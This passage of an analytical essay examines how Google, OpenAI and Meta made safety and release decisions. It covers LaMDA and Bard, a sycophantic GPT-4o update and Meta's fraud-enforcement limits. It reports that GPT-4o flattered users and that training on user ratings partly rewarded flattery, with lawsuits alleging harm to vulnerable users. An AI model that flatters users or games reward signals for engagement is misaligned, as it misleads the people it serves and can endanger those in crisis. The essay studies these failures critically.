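Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. An anonymous former employee alleged instead, in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before sending the product to leadership. Google called this one person's view and an inaccurate account of how it launches AI products.

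The most important disagreement is over what the senior leaders knew. If Gennai passed on all the warnings, the leaders knowingly accepted the risk, and Bard's approval was not a false one by the company's own standards, regardless of the advice it gave pilots. If she removed some of the warnings, the leaders may have approved a product they would have refused with full information. The evaluation isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

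### How approval chains turn small errors into large ones

An organisation can reject many good projects even if its reviewers are competent and don't fear blame. The economists Sah and Stiglitz argued in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) that how an organisation arranges its decision makers affects how their individual mistakes combine. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they worked out the consequences for any number of reviewers. The reviewers in their model all want the same thing, but each judges a project imperfectly and reports only a yes or a no.

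Suppose five reviewers judge each project independently, and each wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable projects and wrongly passes 30% of unacceptable ones. If all five must approve, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of acceptable projects pass, as do 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of unacceptable ones. If one approval is enough, an unacceptable project fails only when all five reviewers reject it, so 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, of unacceptable projects pass.

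| Approvals needed out of five | Acceptable projects that pass | Unacceptable projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 59% | 0.24% |
| Four | 92% | 3.1% |
| Three | 99% | 16% |
| One | Over 99.9% | 83% |

The right rule depends on the mix of projects and on what the mistakes cost. Let α be the share of projects that are acceptable, *z*₁ the gain from an acceptable project and *z*₂ the loss from an unacceptable one. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the shares of each kind that pass, the company should choose the rule that makes

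α*z*₁*h*₁ − (1 − α)*z*₂*h*₂

as large as possible, leaving aside the cost of the reviews. If half of all projects are acceptable, requiring the fifth approval pays only when an unacceptable project loses more than about 11.6 times what an acceptable one earns. Unanimity therefore makes sense for a model that might help someone build a weapon. It is much harder to justify for a feature whose worst likely failure is an embarrassing answer.

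Reviewing projects one step at a time also delays them. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a hierarchy if each level sees only the projects that the level below has approved. This saves work, because the unacceptable projects in the example need only 1.4 reviews on average before somebody stops them. But if each review takes a month, every project that passes takes five months, while a committee whose members all worked at once could finish in one. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a competitor's actions during such a delay can reduce a project's value, as Google feared after ChatGPT's release.

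The other extreme is what they call a polyarchy, in which a project rejected by one unit can go to another, and any single approval is enough. The AI industry works a little like this. Google refused to release its chatbot, so De Freitas and Shazeer left and released a different one, and OpenAI released ChatGPT without needing Google's consent. A company with a very strict review can avoid releasing a dangerous product itself, but this may do little to keep such products from the public if several other companies can build them.

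These results change a great deal when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always agree, 90% of acceptable projects and 30% of unacceptable ones pass under every rule, and four of the reviewers add nothing. For a milder case, suppose the five rely on the same test report and reach the same verdict on half of all projects, and judge the other half independently. If all five must approve, 75% of acceptable projects then pass, up from 59% when every verdict is independent. But the share of unacceptable projects that pass rises from 0.24% to 15%, about 60 times as many.

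Reviewers at one company may make the same mistakes because they use the same tests, remember the same scandals or report to the same executive. Pressure from the top can also make every reviewer more lenient at once. If it raised each reviewer's chance of passing an unacceptable project from 30% to 80%, about a third of such projects would get through even if five reviewers had to approve them. The code red may have had this effect, but nobody outside Google has the data to measure it.

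The model is only an analogy for what happened to LaMDA. Google hasn't disclosed how many people had to agree to a release or how often they were wrong. The spokesman said the chatbot went through many reviews and stayed inside the company for various reasons. That is consistent with a series of reviews in which any one objection could block the release, but also with a few executives repeatedly refusing it.

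### Did divisional metrics cause the delay?

There is some evidence that safety standards slowed Google down. Executives cited safety and fairness when they refused to release the chatbot, and Bloomberg found that product and engineering staff often blamed the company's slowness on its commitment to ethics. One former employee said engineers had struggled even to get access to Google's most advanced models before the code red.

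However, managers had not hidden LaMDA from Pichai, the chief executive. He had presented it on stage and knew that its creators might leave, but still wouldn't promise to release it. The safety and fairness standards were also company-wide. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) repeats the company's commitment to go ahead where the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks. A project whose benefits only slightly exceeded its risks would fail this test, and its rejection would reflect company policy rather than a reviewer's private incentives.

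The ethics teams also seem to have had too little power to hold a product back for years. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, apart from those for research papers, Google Cloud and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. The anonymous former employee in Fox Business said that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests to test their work, and that people had to launch products to get promoted. Another former employee told Bloomberg reporters, in an article carried by Insurance Journal, that managers discouraged work on fairness so strongly that it affected the employee's performance review. If these accounts are typical, Google's team targets rewarded launching, which would explain false approvals better than a long delay.

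A simpler explanation is that Google had more to lose than a startup. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that earlier controversies had made executives wary of damaging the company's reputation and its search-advertising business. One such controversy began in late 2020, when the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru said Google had fired her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her. Its search business was worth $149 billion, according to Deccan Herald, so if a chatbot's bad answers had cost it 1% of that, it would have lost about $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no comparable business to protect, so releasing the same chatbot could have been a reasonable risk for OpenAI but not for Google.

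Executives may still have framed the decision too narrowly. When someone asked for a demo, they could picture the headlines if it went wrong, but the harm from letting a competitor go first was harder to imagine. This is an inference, because no published record shows how they weighed the two. On the available evidence, the executives' concern for reputation and search revenue explains the delay better than any measure Google used to judge its safety teams. The safety and fairness standard gave them a reason to refuse, and they may well have believed in it.

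### A better product or a lower standard

Bard was a different product from the LaMDA of 2020 and 2021, so its launch does not show that Google should have released LaMDA then. Google told the Wall Street Journal that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, and Gennai said that Bard launched with extra guardrails and disclaimers. But accuracy was still a problem, and some of Google's reviewers thought the chatbot was not ready.

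There is stronger evidence that Google changed its standard. Its presentation described a plan to recalibrate risk, and Gennai suggested a lower score for fairness. The company told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for a release, and that it wanted to give Bard to testers, even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the faults of products labeled "experiment".

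A company can have good reasons to lower its standard. Suppose that launching a chatbot would bring Google $200 million but cost it $500 million in expected damage to its reputation (invented figures). If waiting costs nothing, Google should wait. But if a rival's chatbot will take $1 billion of search revenue unless Google responds, Google should launch, because it would lose $300 million instead of $1 billion. Both decisions are correct when Google makes them, even though the chatbot is the same. ChatGPT may also have reduced the damage from a bad answer by getting people used to chatbots that made things up.

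This reasoning only covers Google's interests. Google's new competitor did not make Bard's scuba diving advice any less dangerous to a user who followed it. Bard's launch is therefore good evidence that Google's risk appetite had grown, weak evidence that executives had been wrong to hold back LaMDA, and no evidence that the public should have accepted the risk of either chatbot.

ChatGPT's success doesn't settle whether Google was right to hold its own chatbot back, because it was much less certain in 2020 that many people wanted one. Judging the earlier refusals by that success would be the same use of hindsight that Thaler criticizes in chief executives, except that it would punish caution instead of boldness.

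### Google's reviews since Bard

Google carried out more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, and said they covered all generative AI projects. This commitment was much broader than the mostly voluntary system employees had described that April. Google also began merging these reviews into its company-wide risk management system, but the former employee who spoke to Fox Business alleged that the risk assessment had shifted from how models might affect users to how they might harm the business.

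Google was also restructuring its responsible innovation team, which had lost its leader, according to a January 2024 Wired report summarised in OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that about 90% of the team moved to the trust and safety department. In April 2024, Google moved a separate Responsible AI team into Google DeepMind, where it was to have a larger role earlier in development, according to *Google squashes AI teams together in push for fresh models* (2024). Reviewers who join a project early can fix problems before a launch date is near, but they may also find it harder to oppose colleagues they have worked with for months.

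Google now reviews models and the applications built on them separately. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes different requirements for each, with executive reviewers making the launch decision. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while applications go through central expert reviews and several other forums. A council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on long-term risks. The 2026 report doesn't specify who sits on the Launch Review forum or how many members must agree, so outsiders can't tell how strict the process is.

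Google's policy for the most severe risks includes a version of the argument that helped Bard launch. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider what other public models can already do when it decides whether a model's risk of misuse is acceptable. Under this marginal-risk argument, which Anthropic's policy also covers, a competitor's careless launch can make it easier for Google to approve its own. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several changes in this version but called its governance section "thin" and noted that it still relies on internal judgment.

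What counts as a launch has also been disputed. Gennai defended her handling of Bard partly by saying that it was a preview, and that the usual review steps were not typical for previews. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and it had still not published one when *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) appeared on 9 April. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. According to Fortune (2025), British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust and asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. The 2026 framework requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but Google can waive the assessment for low-risk releases, such as access for a small group of trusted testers.

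## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them excessively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and has admitted that it was wrong to release it, whereas it is still debatable whether Google was wrong to hold its chatbot back.

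OpenAI explained its decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Together, the two accounts show which tests the update passed, who objected and why the objection failed.

### How the update became sycophantic

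OpenAI's engineers usually develop many small changes to a model's training, test them separately and then combine them. In reinforcement learning, one stage of this training, the model writes answers and several reward signals score them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff decide how much weight each signal gets.

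For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weight from the main signal to user ratings can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. In an invented example, the honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 7.2 to 6.6. Reducing the main signal's weight to 60% puts the flattering answer ahead, at 7.2 to 6.4.

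OpenAI had long trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which it collected through ChatGPT millions of times a day. Some staff had warned about overusing such signals, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates, according to a Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, also prohibited flattery, as Fortune pointed out at the time.

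### What each test covered

Engineers produced many versions of the update, and OpenAI narrowed them down to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. It then gave these to small groups of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

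HH still had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it feels to use. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
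| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| User trial | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | The best of the candidates |
| Vibe check | Expert staff's impression of the model | Slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | No such test in the release process | None |
| Emotional-reliance evaluation | Research under way, but not yet part of the release process | None |

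The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users, and someone whom a chatbot flatters into a bad decision is usually not one. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (making things up), but it used the results mostly to track progress. The company's Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, so it was not designed to catch a change in personality. After a release, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but they did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

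Flattery could improve a model's results in the user trial. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes a Stanford study in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots. Those who got sycophantic answers felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. Yet volunteers rated a chatbot's answers more highly and trusted it more when it endorsed their behaviour. If ChatGPT's users respond the same way, a company that compares many versions and picks the one with the best ratings is partly selecting for flattery.

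Averages also hide harm to a few people. Suppose an update makes 150 of the 100,000 users in a trial dependent on the chatbot, so that they return every day instead of every other day. The share of users who return on a given day goes up by 0.075 percentage points, so the trial would record the harm as a very small improvement.

### The launch and the retreat

OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users in the trial had liked the model. Neither account names the person who made the decision, although Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

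The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if the team's concerns never reached the decision makers as a warning about sycophancy. If the decision makers did know, they gave the problem too little weight.

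The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were annoying in this way. The company kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. HH was therefore a false approval by OpenAI's own account, while GG seems to have been firm-wide acceptable. Neither judgement establishes whether GG was safe enough for the hundreds of millions of people who used it.

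### Why attention moves to what a company can measure

Economists have a standard explanation for why organisations neglect what they don't measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from the other tasks. For example, critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

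If one task is measurable and the other is not, the best bonus rate for the measurable task in the model is

(*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *r*σ²*D*).

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. For each extra unit of measured effort, the worker drops *k* units of unmeasured effort. In the denominator, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of random error in the measurement, and *D* is larger when the worker responds less to a bonus. The numerator is the important part because a bonus does more harm than good if *kB*₂ is greater than *B*₁, even if the measurement contains no error.

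Suppose a team has 40 working days before a launch, which it can spend on improving the user-trial score or on looking for problems that no test covers. The update's value to the company, in thousands of dollars, is the days spent on the first task multiplied by the days spent on the second. A team on a fixed salary might spend 20 days on each, which makes the update worth $400,000. If the company offers a bonus for the trial score, the team might put in 44 days' work and spend 42 of them on the score. The update is then worth only $84,000, although the team has worked harder and the score has gone up. Holmström and Milgrom analyze a case in which the unmeasured task is essential and the worker can switch freely between the two. They prove that any bonus makes the worker abandon the unmeasured task, so a fixed wage is best.

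Something like this may explain why OpenAI had detailed usage figures but no release test for sycophancy. In early 2023 it hired an audience-measurement company to count how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

There are two problems with applying the model to OpenAI. First, the model concerns pay, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anybody's bonus or promotion depended on usage. Second, sycophancy could be measured, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that research part of its release process, which looks more like a choice of priorities than an inability to measure sycophancy.

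Holmström and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the first doesn't distract the second. OpenAI divided its work in a similar way, with usage figures on the product team and expert judgement on the Model Behavior team. This partly worked, because the Model Behavior team noticed the problem. But Holmström and Milgrom's model doesn't cover the decision that followed, when someone had to choose between one team's figures and the other team's opinion.

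### Weighing a number against a feeling

Overruling experts who have only a vague objection can be reasonable, so relying on the trial's results was not obviously a mistake. How much weight the results deserved depends on whether a bad update would have done badly in the trial.

As an example with invented figures, suppose that one update in ten has a serious flaw, and that expert testers say 90% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones feel "off". If they object to an update, the chance that it is flawed is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. Suppose the user trial then goes well. If trials go well for 90% of sound updates but only 10% of flawed ones, the chance of a flaw drops to 3.6%, and launching looks sensible. But if the flaw is that the model flatters people, the trial may go well for 90% of flawed updates too, in which case the good result leaves the chance of a flaw at 25%.

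OpenAI seems to have made roughly this mistake. It later concluded that the trial lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy and that the testers had been noticing something its other measures missed.

Fear of blame could have had the same effect, because an executive who launches a model with good figures can cite those figures if the model fails. This is an inference, and neither account of the launch contains direct evidence for it.

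### The harms and the lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH can't have caused most of these cases, because it was the default model for only a few days. The cases are better evidence about GPT-4o as a whole, including the versions that OpenAI kept.

The same is true of the lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January, months before HH, and blame "deliberate design choices". OpenAI expressed sympathy and later acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In an amended complaint,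 the parents accused the company of shortening safety testing and weakening protections against self-harm to increase engagement.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The claim concerns the original launch in May 2024, when the plaintiffs say OpenAI skipped months of testing to get ahead of Google. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to California Insider's *OpenAI Hit With 7 Lawsuits Alleging ChatGPT Coached Users to Suicide*.

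By December 2026, one San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules on defective products. Eight state attorneys general also sued the company on 14 October 2026, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. These are allegations, and the account of the April launch supports a weaker claim, that OpenAI preferred a version that people used more and overlooked why they used it more.

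### Can bad behaviour now block a launch?

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch.

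OpenAI did some of this quickly. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it listed less sycophancy among the model's main improvements. But the release process still had gaps. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who may be delusional or manic. Neither test existed when the August version launched. The table shows how that version and its October replacement scored (1 is a perfect score).

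| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations showing intent to self-harm (existing test) | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 |

The August model did fairly well on an established test but failed most of a closely related one written later. The contrast is partly artificial, because OpenAI deliberately built the new tests from cases its models handled badly, and the scores don't represent ordinary conversations. Still, the large improvement within two months suggests that the company could fix these problems once it began measuring them.

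Better tests haven't removed the need for judgement. OpenAI asked doctors and psychologists to review more than 1,800 answers about mental health, and the reviewers disagreed on whether an answer was desirable as much as 29% of the time, according to Platformer. A rule that blocks bad behaviour must therefore specify whose opinion counts when experts disagree.

The pressure to grow also continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman issued a "code red" to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, Newsday reported. According to the Wall Street Journal, his memo also referred to the kind of user signals behind GPT-4o's success.

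OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, which is probably true of most users. But in a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so the study doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes. Even so, the result shows why a target for daily users is a poor guide to their welfare, since someone who can't stop using ChatGPT counts towards it as much as someone who finds it helpful.

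By August 2026, OpenAI had included mental health in its safety evaluations of an update to GPT-5.6 and added its first tests designed for users under 18, so risks that had no test in April 2025 now have one. It is less clear whether a bad result would stop a launch. The October 2025 addendum contains no minimum score, and OpenAI has not made public a case in which its own experts' sense that a model felt wrong led it to hold back an update that users liked.

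## Meta's product reviews and its revenue limit on fraud enforcement

At OpenAI, experienced testers noticed a fault in GPT-4o that the metrics did not show. Also in April 2025, Meta was introducing a system under which most changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would no longer go to a human reviewer by default. According to leaked documents, Meta had also capped the revenue that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost the company. Both arrangements constrain safety work through a standing rule, so nobody has to overrule individual reviewers.

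### A questionnaire instead of a reviewer

For years, Meta's product teams could not release a feature to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. The assessors asked whether it might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Allyn and Bond (2025), reporters at the US public radio network NPR, obtained internal documents and reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

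Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system. The decision lists the project's risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team can launch once it has itself confirmed that it meets them. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

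Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a feature has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would cost Meta $5 million. A human review would be certain to find the flaw but would delay the launch, at a cost of $20,000. The review saves an average of $100,000 in losses, so it is worthwhile for the company. But the product team bears the whole cost of the delay, while other departments deal with much of the damage from a flaw. If the team bears only 10% of the loss, the review is worth $10,000 to it, and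 it will launch without one. It would ask for a review only if it bore more than 20% of the loss.

Automation could also prevent some false rejections. A reviewer who expects more blame for a bad approval than for a needless refusal may block harmless features, whereas a written rule applies equally to every team's features. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI because people can only do so much in a given time, but that people also need to check the automated systems. An anonymous former employee thought faster reviews would be "self-defeating" because outsiders who scrutinize Meta's new products regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

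### How much Meta has automated

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for novel and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. But according to the documents, it was considering automation in AI safety, risks to young people and "integrity", a category that includes violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts could be true, because sensitive areas also involve many routine decisions. Much then depends on who separates the routine cases from the risky ones, and in the process NPR described, the product team does a lot of that sorting through its answers and its choice of whether to request a human review.

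Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. Sherman confirmed that Meta uses the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that people write the rules in advance and the system applies them. A new product might, for example, have to pass a set of rules on deleting data before a final human review. Any issue that the system flags or doesn't cover goes to a person.

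This arrangement should work well for risks that the rule writers foresaw. It works less well if a team, through haste or ignorance, leaves out the unusual feature of its project, because the system then has nothing to flag. The campaign group EPIC objects more broadly, in *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, that an assessor has to understand who will use a product, in what context, and whom it will affect.

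Meta's review process is partly separate in the European Union. Meta said in an internal announcement that its European headquarters in Ireland would remain responsible for decisions about products and user data in the EU. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to police harmful content more strictly, which suggests that who reviewed a feature depended on the law as well as the size of the risk.

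In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 people in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, told staff that the move away from "bespoke, manual reviews" had produced more accurate and reliable results. CPO Magazine reported that the cuts included people responsible for AI safety.

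By March 2026, Meta had expanded its privacy review into a Risk Review programme that also covers safety and security. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, wrote that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and important problems. The aim is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". The system also scans proposals and code during development. This helps because teams can fix problems with less work before they have built the whole feature.

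Protti's article contains no error rates, so outsiders can't check whether the results have improved. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. If it conducted 30,000, automated 90% of them and made a serious mistake in 1% of the automated ones, 270 flawed features would launch every year. An audit of 100 randomly chosen automated decisions would still have a 37% chance of finding no serious mistakes. How much reassurance the audits provide therefore depends on their size, which Meta has not published.

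### The 0.15% limit

Meta's limit on fraud enforcement applied to advertising, not to the release of AI models. It is instructive because companies almost never disclose how much revenue they allow a safety team to cost them.

Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz disclosed the limit in November 2025, in an article included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In internal documents, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. About $7 billion a year came from "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud. Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion of these ads every day.

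According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of the year. Meta took in about $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. Revenue lost from legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake counted toward the limit. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious. We have specific revenue guardrails."

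Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that posed the most legal risk. If the team had used its whole $135 million allowance on those ads, it could have removed just under 4% of them, measured by revenue. The true share may have been higher because advertisers bid for space in an auction. When Meta removes a scam ad, another advertiser can take the space, and Meta loses only the difference in price. If replacement ads recovered 80% of the lost revenue, the team could have removed about 19% within the same allowance. Reuters doesn't specify whether Meta counted the loss before or after replacement.

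A fixed limit can also stop enforcement that would benefit the company. Suppose the team has used up its allowance and finds a fraud ring whose removal would cost Meta $2 million in revenue but save it $3 million in fines and lost trust. Leadership would want the team to act, but the limit would prevent it, which is a false rejection of a safety measure rather than a product. If removal would save Meta only $1 million but save the victims $20 million, blocking it would benefit the company at the public's expense.

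### When Meta banned an advertiser

Meta's automated systems estimated the chance that each advertiser was committing fraud, and the company banned an advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95%. If the estimates were accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% would be fraudsters, but Meta would ban none of them.

Such a threshold implies a judgement about the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the chance of fraud, *F* the cost of leaving a fraudster in place and *H* the cost of banning an honest advertiser. If banning and doing nothing are the only options, a company should ban when

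*pF* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

At a threshold of 95%, the two sides are equal when *H* is 19 times *F*. This would mean that Meta considers losing one honest advertiser as bad as keeping 19 fraudulent ones.

Meta's other option was "penalty bids", which made likely scammers below the 95% threshold pay more to win ad auctions. Fewer people then saw the ads, but Meta earned more from each one it sold. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But the policy let Meta keep some very doubtful customers, such as Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers. More than half the company's ads broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged it more and cut ties only later.

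Meta also treated advertisers differently depending on how much they spent. A small advertiser could remain until Meta had flagged it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes. The revenue at stake, not the probability of fraud, can explain this difference.

### Fines, revenue and the decision at the top

Meta also compared the cost of enforcement with the cost of fines. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads, according to one document. In another, from November 2024, staff concluded that the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from the legally riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. According to the same document, the leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation, instead of voluntarily agreeing to vet advertisers more thoroughly. Stone denied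 that this was company policy.

Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to verify its advertisers there. Taiwan's digital ministry said that stricter rules had reduced investment scam ads by 96%. However, Meta's algorithms showed many of the blocked ads to users in other countries instead, and staff noted that the harm would move along with the revenue. A company-wide count would therefore have shown a smaller improvement than Taiwan's figures did.

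Meta's leadership knew about these risks. In 2025, the company gave scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks. Executives had presented a "moderate" enforcement plan to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in October 2024. They then aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, and to 5.8% in 2027. A good deal of fraud therefore seems to have been acceptable to the firm as a whole, at least for a time. Aggregated risk reporting gave the leadership a fuller picture, but a ranking of risks to Meta includes victims' lost savings only if they lead to fines, lawsuits or lost trust.

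At lower levels of the company, revenue departments had something close to a veto. In May 2025, staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had generated $28 million in prohibited ads in one month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled many of them, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to check that the colleagues in charge of ad growth would not object. Stone said that these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

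### Meta's objections and the lawsuits

Stone told Reuters the documents gave "a selective view" of how Meta deals with fraud. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to provide a better estimate. According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025.

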